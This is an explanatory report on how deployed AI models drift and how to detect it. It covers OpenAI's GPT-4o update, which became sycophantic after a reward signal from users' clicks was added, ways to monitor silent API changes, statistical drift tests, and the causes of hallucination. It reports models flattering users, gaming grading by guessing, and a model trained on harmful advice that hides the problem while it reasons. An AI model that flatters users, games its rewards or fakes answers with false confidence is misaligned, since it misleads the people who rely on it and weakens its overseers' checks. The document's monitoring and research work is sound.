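In April 2025, OpenAI deliberately changed the weights of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, whereas Anthropic's incidents involved no change to the weights. OpenAI had already released several updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness under the same name. This one made the model markedly more sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

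OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the likely cause. In one stage of training, a model generates answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately.

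The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and released the update because of the trial results. It did not announce the update beforehand because it expected the change to be subtle. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough problems to alter the system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the old version.

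OpenAI reacted within days, while Anthropic took weeks. The difference probably has more to do with the faults than with the companies. OpenAI's update reached all its users within two days, and a single reply could reveal the flattery. A larger trial of the same kind would not have helped, because it would still have measured how much people liked the answers, and the model had become too good at producing answers people liked.

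### Measuring change from outside

Without such disclosures, outsiders have to find changes by sending requests and comparing the replies. Chen, Zaharia and Zou began this work in 2023 by comparing the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Later researchers looked for changes made without a new version name.

The cheapest method comes from Chauvin and colleagues. They send a model the letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, plus the log probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens. Any arbitrary prompt will do, because retraining or quantization usually alters all the weights a little. They collect *N* replies at one time and *N* at another, average each token's log probability within each set, and compute the mean gap:

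S = (1/n) Σ_i |a_i(before) − a_i(after)|

Here *n* is the number of different tokens seen, and *a_i* is the average log probability of token *i*. If one token's average moves from −0.5 to −0.9 and another's from −2.0 to −1.7, then S = (0.4 + 0.3)/2 = 0.35.

Because the values vary between identical requests, S is above zero even when nothing has changed. To test whether 0.35 is unusually high, the researchers pool all 2*N* replies, split them at random into two equal groups and recompute S, repeating this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an S of at least 0.35. If only one split in a thousand does, chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

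They tested the method on 290 altered copies of five small open models, made by retraining the models slightly, deleting some weights or adding noise. The method's AUC, here the chance that an altered copy gets a higher S than an unaltered one, was 0.915. The AUC was 0.878 for asking 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and 0.670 for comparing longer replies to 25 prompts. The uncertainty ranges of the first two overlap, so the new method may not be more accurate than the algebra questions. At GPT-4.1 prices, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 with the new method, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with the longer replies.

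That made it affordable to monitor many endpoints. Chauvin and colleagues followed 189 endpoints, each a single model as served by one provider, every hour for more than four months. They flagged a change only if S was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models whose weights anyone can download, so publishing a model's weights does not guarantee that a hosted copy stays the same. They found no suspected changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

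Nobody confirmed the 37 suspected changes. The paper reports that four providers were contacted about earlier ones. Two did not answer and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said that it makes changes regularly. The method cannot show what changed or whether the answers got worse. One alarm probably came from a superficial change in how the provider converted tokens into text. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log probabilities.

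In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect model changes without log probabilities. They search for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely next token, so an unchanged model sometimes outputs one and sometimes the other, even at temperature zero. A small change to the weights breaks the tie, and one of the two tokens stops appearing. Checking daily for 23 days, they detected lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints.

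Companies can also serve the same open model differently. Leshin and colleagues monitored the model Kimi K2 at several providers in November 2025. The service run by its creator, Moonshot, was stable throughout, but at DeepInfra nearly every check signalled a change. In December, another provider, Parasail, confirmed that one alarm coincided with a move to different hardware after a machine failed.

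### When the behaviour itself changes

A shift in token probabilities may make no difference to users, so some researchers measure behaviour directly. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a second language model play a user who drifts into conspiracy theories or signs of mania over 20 turns. Graders marked each of the chatbot's replies for harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, and for helpful behaviour, such as suggesting outside support. In October 2025 the researchers tested ChatGPT-5 through the API and compared the results with an existing benchmark's August results for the same 14 opening messages. Harmful behaviours had outnumbered helpful ones by about ten to one in August, but helpful ones were well ahead by October.

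GPT-4o scored about the same in both months, so a difference in the test set-up is unlikely to explain the reversal. The size of the reversal is less certain, because GPT-5 assigned these scores. Human graders, who marked only the October conversations, put helpful behaviours ahead by about 2.6 to one. The requests used the name "gpt-5-chat-latest", which, according to OpenAI's documentation, points to whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT is currently using. Developers could therefore know that the model might change, but not when or how.

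Consumer apps are harder to track. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) put the same policy questions to five chatbot configurations twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026, and found three changes in the services. The clearest was in the chatbot from the French company Mistral. Its average confidence in its judgments of presidential actions fell from 4.05 to 2.92 on a five-point scale and stayed down, and the only visible sign of the change was a redesigned menu.

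Anthropic's Opus 5 gave unusually neutral scores to presidential actions on five days in the week before its successor came out. At the highest effort setting, 14% of its scores on those days were exactly zero, compared with 2.5% or less on other days. It then went back to normal, and the cause is unknown. Vasilyev picked out the five days after looking at the data, which makes such a pattern easier to find by chance. But scores also differed between all the days before the successor's release and all the days after it, a comparison that does not depend on that choice.

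### Is it a real decline?

Both of Anthropic's investigations began slowly because the first complaints looked like part of the usual mix of good and bad feedback. Users can also think a model has declined when it hasn't. Somebody who moves from simple scripts to large programs will see more failures from the same model, and reports of a decline make people notice errors they would once have ignored.

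Measurements are noisy too. If a model passes about half of a set of *n* tasks, the 95% margin of error on its pass rate is roughly 1.96 × √(0.25/n). For 50 tasks, that is about 14 percentage points. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* gives nearly the same threshold, 13.8 points, for a public tracker that runs 50 programming tasks a day through Claude Code. A 3-point margin requires about 1,070 tasks, and even then a true 3-point drop would cross the threshold only about half the time.

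The outside figures quoted during the Claude Code dispute do not settle whether Claude's code got worse. Nolan reports that the head of one security company said his team had measured a 47% drop in its quality, but the article does not explain how. It also cites tests by the security company Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. These rates are too close to be good evidence of a decline.

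*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) recommends a null test, in which researchers first compare two samples from the same unchanged model. The gap between them shows how much apparent drift noise alone can produce. Vasilyev could do something similar because he asked every question twice a day. Two runs on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on a scale from −5 to +5. Runs on consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points, most likely because he shuffled the order of the questions each day. Without the same-day pairs, he could have mistaken the effect of the shuffling for a change in the chatbots.

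### What deployers can do

The simplest precaution is version pinning, which means requesting a dated version of a model, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", instead of a general name that the provider redirects to the newest version. Chauvin and colleagues detected no change in that dated version between June and December 2025. Deployers who use the API also write their own system prompts and choose their own reasoning settings, so they avoided all three 2026 problems with Claude Code.

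Pinning a model version would not have protected customers from the bugs of August 2025, which arose in routing and serving software while customers were already requesting specific models. Requesting a model by its exact name also does not guarantee getting the same weights. In January 2026 the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for "Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3" to a different model twice the size. Together AI recorded the switch in its public changelog, and Chauvin and colleagues detected it independently. An unannounced switch would be harder to detect. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) cites a method that uses eight questions to tell 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy, but it also cites research concluding that software tests alone cannot reliably detect subtle substitutions.

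Deployers can get full control by running downloaded weights on their own machines, but they then have to maintain those machines, and many of the strongest models cannot be downloaded.

Everyone else needs their own regression tests. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose that deployers write down what their application requires, group test prompts by type of risk, and set a threshold for each group. For a programming assistant, the thresholds might require more than 95% of database code to pass its tests, all structured output to follow the required format, and all code to pass its security checks. Separate thresholds matter because a rise in the overall score can hide a failure in one group. If an update misses any threshold, a person reviews it before the deployer adopts it.

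Chishti and colleagues ran a small trial of 25 prompts on seven Claude models, repeating each prompt three to five times. Database and login code held up well across versions, while structured output often broke. One database function passed every test with Sonnet 4 and failed one the next day, which they read as a sign of a silent change. With so few runs, chance explains the failure just as well. Requiring a 100% pass rate has a similar weakness, since the true failure rate could still be about 1% after 300 clean tests. The researchers acknowledge that nobody yet has a principled way to set the thresholds or the number of runs.

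The tests also have to use the same reasoning setting as the product. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice, up to three quarters of which was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its behaviour looked the same as if it had been trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, its answers became steadily worse as the share of harmful advice rose. A deployer who tests with reasoning on and later turns it off to save money could release a model with a problem that the tests didn't detect.

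Reviewing an update before adoption works only if the deployer can refuse it. When the provider changes something without notice, the new behaviour is already in use, and tests can only limit how long it goes unnoticed. To keep testing costs down, the deployer can run a cheap probability check every hour and the full test suite whenever that check raises an alarm. The deployer also needs a fallback, such as a second provider or a way to switch the feature off.

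Providers eventually retire pinned versions, and a version's test results are a poor guide to how its replacement will perform. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three successive generations of four families of small open models on tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety. Scores changed by an average of 8 percentage points between successive generations, compared with about 2 points expected from sampling noise alone. Nearly half of the changes were for the worse.

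## How can drift be detected before the correct answers are known?

The most reliable way to find drift is to keep comparing a system's outputs with the correct answers. If a bank's fraud model misclassified 5% of payments in March and 7% in June, it has probably got worse, provided the bank checked enough payments and picked them at random. Complaints can't replace a random sample, because customers report a wrongly blocked card at once but may never notice a small fraudulent payment.

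### Waiting for enough answers

A standard formula gives the number of labelled cases the bank needs in each period to tell an old error rate p₁ from a new one p₂:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, counting apparent changes in either direction. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size. To detect a rise from 5% to 7%, the bank needs about 2,200 random labelled cases per period. A rise from 5% to 6% requires about 8,100, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed. Small customer subgroups often have far fewer labelled cases.

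With too few cases, random variation can hide a change. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a lender that takes on 100 customers with an average predicted default risk of 5%. After a year, the lender can check whether about five defaulted. But even if the prediction was exactly right, one to nine defaults would be unsurprising, so this check would catch only a very large error.

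Waiting for outcomes can take longer than collecting enough cases. A lender that makes 500 loans a month needs more than four months to make 2,200, then another year to learn how the last ones turned out. A model that goes wrong in January could stay in use for about 16 months before the test detects it. The delay varies widely in other fields. A shop knows within days whether a sales forecast was right. A hospital soon learns whether a patient developed sepsis, but it may wait years to learn whether a tumour came back.

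### Signals that need no labels

In the meantime, a team can track quantities that it can measure at once. The table is based on a longer list by Solozobov.

| Signal | What the team compares with the past | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Applicants' ages, incomes and debts | A change may not affect accuracy |
| Scores | The share of cases in each risk band | Scores can stay stable while errors rise |
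| Confidence | The probabilities the model attaches to its answers | A model can be confident and wrong |
| Disagreement | How often two models give different answers | Both models can make the same mistakes |
| Workload | Rejections and manual reviews | Slow drift can stay within the normal range |

If a classifier is well calibrated, its average confidence is a rough estimate of its accuracy. The estimate fails once drift upsets the calibration.

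Inputs are worth tracking as well as scores, because the effects of two input changes on the score can cancel out. For example, a lender's applicants might become younger, which raises their predicted risk, and richer, which lowers it. The average score may barely change even though the model is now scoring a different population.

The way inputs combine can also change, even when each input looks stable on its own. For example, the shares of young applicants and high earners can both stay the same while many more of the young applicants are high earners. Adversarial validation can detect this by training a second classifier to tell old cases from new ones. If the classifier does clearly better than guessing, the inputs have changed.

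None of these signals identifies the cause of a change. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a scorecard that treats more than two credit enquiries in two months as a sign of risk. A new lender then enters the market and checks everybody's credit file for marketing. Everyone now has one more enquiry, so some customers look riskier although their finances are the same. An input monitor would raise the same alarm if the original lender had really attracted riskier customers.

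### The population stability index

Banks usually summarise such changes with the population stability index (PSI). They sort cases into groups and compare each group's share when they built the model with its share now:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose 50% of a lender's applicants used to be low risk, 30% medium and 20% high, and the shares are now 35%, 30% and 35%. The low-risk group contributes (0.35 − 0.50) × ln(0.35/0.50) = 0.053. The medium group contributes nothing, and the high-risk group contributes (0.35 − 0.20) × ln(0.35/0.20) = 0.084. The index is the sum, 0.137. The separate terms also show which groups changed most.

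Under the common rule of raising an alarm at 0.2, this lender would do nothing even though its share of high-risk applicants has nearly doubled. Another common rule, proposed by the credit-scoring author Edward Lewis, treats values from 0.1 to 0.25 as a small change and higher values as a substantial one. These thresholds are conventions, and Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, points out that people use such benchmarks without reference to how often they give false alarms or miss real changes.

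Those error rates depend on the number of cases and groups. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, sets out a rule that takes both into account, based on later work by Yurdakul and Naranjo. With *n* old cases, *m* new ones and *r* groups, the team computes

(n × m) / (n + m) × PSI

If nothing has changed, this quantity approximately follows a chi-square distribution with *r* − 1 degrees of freedom. For three groups, it exceeds 5.99 only 5% of the time. With 50 old and 50 new applicants, the lender's index of 0.137 gives 3.4, which could easily be chance. With 10,000 of each, the same index gives 687, which is too large to be chance. A fixed alarm level of 0.2 would not be triggered in either case.

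Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, measured how often the 0.2 rule raises an alarm when nothing has changed. Singh drew 30 daily batches at random from a dataset of about 30,000 people and compared each with that same dataset. The rule raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 people, on about 12 days with 150, on one or two with 200, and on none with 300. The formula helps explain these false alarms, because with Singh's ten groups and only 50 new cases, chance alone produces an average index of about 9/50, or 0.18.

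The index also fails when a group is empty in one of the two samples, because the logarithm becomes infinite. For data with rare categories, Ba recommends the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure that stays finite.

Singh also tested how well several methods detected a real change, by gradually adding up to 20 years to people's ages. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the share of cases below each value in the old and new data and takes the largest gap between them, did best. It raised an alarm on up to 90% of the days with drift. Adversarial validation did so on at most 46%, and a more elaborate method that compares all inputs together, used with its default settings, detected almost nothing. The simpler test did better partly because Singh changed only one input.

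### When only the answers change

A fixed model computes its scores from the inputs alone, so if P(X) stays the same, the distributions of its scores and confidence do too. When only P(Y|X) changes, monitoring the inputs, scores and confidence will not detect the change. Suppose rents rise sharply, and tenants with a given income and debts now default 10% of the time instead of 5%. If the same kinds of people keep applying, the stability index stays near zero and the model still predicts 5%.

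Solozobov demonstrated this on the 1.37 million loans mentioned earlier, which came from the American company Lending Club. The experiment used a simple model trained on loans from 2008 and ran it on the loans of the next ten years. Four monitors tracked the inputs, the scores and two measures of the model's confidence. Solozobov then altered the records to create drift of a known kind:

- In one version, random noise changed applicants' incomes and debts.
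- Another version had exactly the same noise, and also switched some outcomes between "repaid" and "defaulted".
- A version with pure concept drift left the inputs alone and switched only outcomes, for 3% of loans in 2009 and 25% from 2013 on.

With pure concept drift, every monitor gave exactly the same reading as on the original records in all ten years. The monitors also gave identical readings for noise alone and for noise with switched outcomes. Both results were inevitable because no monitor used the outcomes, and Solozobov presents them as a check that the experiment worked as intended. They do not show how common pure concept drift is. A recession, for example, may change both who applies for loans and who repays them, and an input monitor might then detect the change in repayment indirectly.

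A more practical weakness was that the monitors raised alarms even on the original records, before any noise was added. The input index was above its alarm level every year from 2009, and all four monitors were in alarm every year from 2012. The noise raised the input index by up to another 1.84, but Solozobov could measure that only by comparing the altered records with the originals, which a real lender could not do. Few lenders would leave a model unchanged for ten years, but the same problem can arise over a shorter period whenever a team keeps comparing new cases with an old reference period.

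Solozobov suggests that disagreement between models could reveal concept drift. This can work only if at least one of the models has learned from newer answers. Two fixed models that receive the same mix of inputs will disagree as often as before. To detect a change in P(Y|X), a team needs some information about outcomes, even if early or incomplete, such as missed first payments or disputed card charges.

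### Alarms that do not matter

Testing the stability index against chance, as Ba proposes, prevents false alarms in small samples but can cause alarms about trivial changes in large ones. In a hypothetical example from du Pisanie and colleagues, half of a lender's customers are men when it builds a model and 50.5% are men later, with 100,000 customers each time. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gives a p-value of 0.15%, so the change is almost certainly real, but it is too small to matter, and the stability index is only 0.0001.

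The same thing happened with real forecasts. *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples* (Eck, Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues, 2022) describes the monitoring of IBM models that predict sales of individual products at individual shops. Every Kolmogorov–Smirnov test it reports found highly significant drift, but forecast errors stayed stable. On one day, the largest gap between the old and new distributions of predictions was 6.5 percentage points. With 332,000 cases in each sample, a gap of 0.33 points would have been statistically significant.

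The data covered less than a month, and no model got worse during that time, so Eck and colleagues could not learn which signals give early warning of a decline, as they had hoped. Their results show that significant drift can be harmless, but they don't show that it usually is.

A better test starts from the size of change that would matter. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) proposes such a test for banks. The bank chooses how much change to tolerate, and the alarm threshold then adjusts to the number of cases and risk groups. The paper argues that the usual fixed thresholds prompt banks to rebuild models too often when samples are small and too rarely when they are large.

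du Pisanie and colleagues suggest a measure that is easier to explain to managers. For each group, the team takes the smaller of the old and new shares, and adds these up. In the earlier example this gives 0.35 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.85, so the old and new applicants overlap by 85%. But a bank still has to decide how much overlap is enough, and the answer depends on how the model performs on the groups that have grown.

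### Why repeated checks need a different test

A test's 5% false-alarm rate applies to one planned check. If a team runs an independent test every day for 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. If it tests 20 independent inputs each day, the chance is 64% on the first day. Real checks often share data, so they are not independent and the exact figures differ, but the risk still grows with every check.

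If the number of checks is fixed, the team can divide the 5% equally among them, a method called the Bonferroni correction. Each of thirty checks would get 0.17%. The correction makes real changes harder to detect, and a monitor that runs indefinitely has no fixed number of checks to divide by. For testing many inputs at once, Ba recommends the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms raised.

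An anytime-valid test keeps the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm below a chosen limit, however often the team looks. One way to build such a test is to use up the 5% in smaller and smaller portions. Check number *k* gets

5% × 6 / (π² × k²)

so the first check gets 3.04%, the second 0.76% and the third 0.34%. Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, the portions never total more than 5%, even over infinitely many checks.

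The drawback is that later checks get tiny portions, so they need very strong evidence. *The Cost of Adaptivity* (Shihab and Habib, 2026) uses a more efficient version that gives one portion to each stretch of time and makes each stretch four times as long as the last. A million observations then use only about ten portions for each quantity the team monitors.

A simulation published in August 2026 tested monitors that tracked a classifier's error rate for each kind of object. The classifier had been trained on photographs of ten kinds of object and ran on a stream of 20,000 images. From image 10,000 on, the simulation added more and more noise, and the average error rose from 38.5% to 77.8%. At every step, the analyst could look at whichever rate seemed worst.

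The naive monitor used an ordinary 95% interval, which is valid for one check planned in advance. In all 200 runs it raised a false alarm before any noise appeared, typically after about 320 images. The anytime-valid monitor raised no false alarms in 200 runs and detected the decline every time, but it was slower. Its median alarm came 7,156 images after the noise began, when the noise had reached about 70% of its final strength.

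Some of that delay was unavoidable because the noise grew slowly and did little harm at first. Only about 716 of the 7,156 images showed the kind of object that triggered the alarm. The method was also more cautious than necessary. In a separate comparison, a Bonferroni correction over every possible check gave margins of error as little as half as wide, though it required a fixed end date. The simulation also supplied the correct answer for every image immediately, which few deployed systems can do.

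### A few true labels and many estimated ones

Experts can sometimes work out the correct answer immediately. They can check whether a chatbot's reply is accurate, for example, but their time is expensive and they can't check thousands of replies a day. A model judge, a language model that grades another model's outputs, can do this cheaply but makes mistakes. Prediction-powered inference uses the experts' labels to correct the judge's average grade.

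Suppose experts check 200 random replies and find 24 wrong, or 12%. On the same 200 replies the judge flags 18, or 9%, because it misses 8 of the wrong replies and flags 2 correct ones. The judge also grades 10,000 other replies and flags 8% of them. On the shared replies its figure was 3 points too low, so the corrected estimate is 8% + 3% = 11%. In general:

estimate = judge's average on the unlabelled cases + average of (expert's label − judge's label) on the labelled cases

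The 95% margin of error is about 3.1 percentage points, compared with 4.5 for the 200 expert labels alone. Without the judge, the experts would need to label about 420 replies to reach 3.1 points. The margin is smaller because the experts and the judge agree on 95% of the replies they both labeled, so the correction varies less from sample to sample than the experts' error count does. A worse judge widens the margin, but the estimate is still right on average. If the judge is useless, an adjustable weight can reduce its contribution to zero.

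*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026) tested this on 568 AI assistant conversations that experts had already marked as safe or risky. The judge overestimated the share of risky conversations by about 13 percentage points. With 100 expert labels, the corrected estimates had margins of error 16 to 20% narrower than those from the labels alone, making them as precise as estimates from 143 to 157 labels without the judge.

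*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a monitor by combining the corrected estimate with an anytime-valid test. Before release, the team deploying the system calculates an upper bound on its normal error rate and chooses how large a rise to tolerate. After release, the monitor keeps updating a lower bound on the average error rate since monitoring began. It raises an alarm when this lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerated rise. The test measures errors, so harmless changes in the inputs do not count towards an alarm.

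Zhang and colleagues compared their monitor, which used one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases at each step, with one that used only true labels. In an image test, the true average error crossed the limit at step 600. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 760 and the labels-only monitor at about step 800. A monitor without any labels never raised an alarm. In a test with a small language model, the error crossed the limit at step 280, and the combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for the labels-only monitor. Better judges shortened the delay further. These gains are useful but modest, and the settings in the image test allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm.

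The method rests on several conditions:

- The labelled cases must be a random sample of the same stream as the unlabelled ones. Merad and colleagues call this the assumption that fails most often in practice, typically because a team reuses labels from an earlier period. If the judge was accurate on January's English replies but misses errors in the Spanish ones that arrive in March, January's labels will not correct it.
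- Expert labels must keep arriving. The version by Merad and colleagues needs roughly 50 in every batch, because its guarantee is only approximate for small numbers. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee also holds for small samples.
- Someone must be able to determine the correct answer now. Experts can check a chatbot's reply today, but no expert can say today whether a particular borrower will default next year.

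A long period of low error can also delay the alarm, because the monitor averages all errors since release. Suppose the error rate is 5% for 100 weeks, then jumps to 10%, and the alarm limit is 7%. Even with perfect measurement, the average takes 67 weeks to cross the limit. If the jump came after only 10 weeks, it would take 7 weeks. Merad and colleagues recommend averaging over a recent window when a team needs to react quickly.

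### Choosing a response

After an alarm, the team has to decide whether to investigate further, retrain the model, roll it back or stop using it. Research offers limited help with this decision. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and found that software largely automates detection, while investigation and response still depend heavily on people. Of the 78 sources that presented a monitoring approach or tool, only nine had evaluated it in live use, and 45 reported no formal evaluation.

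The team usually has to investigate first because the right response depends on the cause. If a data feed has started to report monthly incomes as yearly ones, the team should repair the feed. Retraining would fit the model to the faulty figures, and the model would then be wrong again once the feed was repaired. Rolling back to the previous version makes sense when the trouble began with a new version of the model or its software, but it does not help when the customers have changed, since the previous version learned from even older customer data.

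Retraining suits a lasting change in the cases, but it requires recent correct answers, which teams that rely on label-free monitors often lack. For example, a lender that defines default over 12 months can retrain only on loans that are at least a year old. Retraining can also do harm when the model has influenced the outcomes, as in the hospital examples.

If experts can label cases quickly, an alarm raised without labels is a good reason to pay them to label a random sample of recent cases. The team can use those labels to check whether errors have risen and to retrain the model.

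Meanwhile, the system may still be making decisions. Solozobov proposes steps that depend on the severity of the alarm: more manual review, more cautious decision rules, a formal review of the model and finally a full rollback. Stopping is the safest choice when errors could do serious harm and people can take over the work. A hospital can switch off a sepsis alert and rely on its nurses' usual checks. A bank that switches off its fraud model still has to decide within seconds whether to approve each payment, so it needs simpler rules ready in advance.

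## How often do language models make things up in use, and can the rate be monitored?

For a chatbot, the error rate to watch is often the share of answers in which it makes something up. A language model can state something false about the world, such as the wrong year for a treaty, or add something that the supplied documents do not support, such as a side effect that is not in the leaflet it is summarising. Either is a hallucination if the model presents it as fact.

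Either kind can occur without the other. If a hospital leaflet gives an outdated dose, a summary that repeats it is faithful to the leaflet but false. If the summary adds that paracetamol can damage the liver, which the leaflet doesn't mention, the addition is true but unsupported. Readers can therefore learn little from a published "hallucination rate" unless they know which kind it counts.

### Why training produces errors

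Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that some errors follow from the statistics of training. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. They show that this leads to false statements even if every sentence in the text is true.

The proof compares writing true statements with recognising them. Take a test set in which half the statements are true and half are false ones picked at random. Any language model can sort them, by accepting a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. Then

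error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model assigns to the statements it accepts and how often those statements actually occur.

Suppose a model has never seen a certain person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364 (there are 364 false dates). The model rejects every date, including the true one, so it is wrong on the half of the test set that shows the true date. The formula then gives a writing error of at least 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate when it guesses a date is 364/365, also 99.7%.

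A model does well on facts that appear often in its training text, such as Einstein's birthday. For arbitrary facts with no pattern behind them, Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% wrong. The result builds on an estimator by Alan Turing. When many items in a sample appear only once, many others probably do not appear at all, and the model will have to guess those. The exact bound is slightly lower, by about one percentage point for a billion training examples if the model is well calibrated.

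Models also make errors for other reasons. In ten trials, one model answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", probably because it processes tokens such as "EEP" rather than single letters. False statements in the training text also cause errors.

The bound applies only to calibrated models straight out of pretraining, so it doesn't show that hallucination is unavoidable in a finished product. Later training can teach a model to decline to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* makes this point against the common belief that hallucinations are inevitable.

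### Why grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined grade this way. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while declining to answer earns zero, so a model scores best by always guessing. Developers choose models and training methods partly by these scores, so a method that makes a model more cautious can appear to make it worse.

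The alternative is to charge for mistakes and tell the model the price. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability *p* of being right gains by answering if

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

which simplifies to p > t. With t = 0.75, a mistake costs 3 points. A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. With t = 0.9, a mistake costs 9 points, the same model expects −1, and it should decline.

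In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions, with and without penalties for wrong answers stated in the question. They also tried a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and declines if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced both wrong and right answers, so it lowered every model's accuracy score. When the question stated the penalties, the safeguard raised every model's score.

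The same trial showed that the models were overconfident. Kalai and colleagues report that all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were right.

### How far the explanation goes

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* names two causes, missing knowledge and a reward for guessing, but does not measure how much each contributes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) raises this point and designs an experiment to separate the two causes. The experiment compares questions about obscure but real facts with questions that have no answer, two cases in which the model knows about equally little but the honest answer differs.

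Benchmarks are only one source of pressure. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones, and the model learns from those ratings. Changing the benchmarks would not change that preference. The paper also argues that fundamental limits guarantee some baseline rate of hallucination, which grading increases. This conflicts less with OpenAI's position than it seems to, because a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and declines everything else never hallucinates, but few people would want it as a general assistant.

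Attempts to train models with penalties for wrong answers have had mixed results. *KARL* (2026) found that rewarding only right answers made the model stop declining to answer altogether. With a fixed scheme of +1 for right, 0 for declining and −1 for wrong, the model declined too much early in training and never recovered. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) got better results with moderate rewards for declining, which cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. Training models to follow a stated confidence threshold is harder. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that an earlier method, which put the threshold in the prompt, failed to teach models to behave differently at different thresholds, and it proposes a replacement.

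How much a model can answer correctly and how well it can judge when to decline seem to be separate skills. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model with only 4 billion parameters to judge its own confidence about as well as frontier models. This may be easier for small models, since a model with no ability in Māori can decline every question in Māori, while one with limited ability has to judge each answer.

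### Current rates

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses its benchmark *AA-Omniscience v1.1* to measure how often models get facts about the world wrong. The benchmark asks difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer doesn't lower it. In late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting leads with 79% right and a net score of 67, which implies it gets about 12% of all questions wrong.

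The benchmark's "hallucination rate" instead divides wrong answers by all questions the model did not get right, including those it declined or answered only partly. For Fable 5.2, the rate is about 12 out of 21, or 57%. The lowest rate is 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon at a medium setting. The table compares Fable 5.2 with a hypothetical, more cautious model.

| Out of 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.2 | Invented cautious model |
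|---|---|---|
| Right | 79 | 40 |
| Wrong | 12 | 3 |
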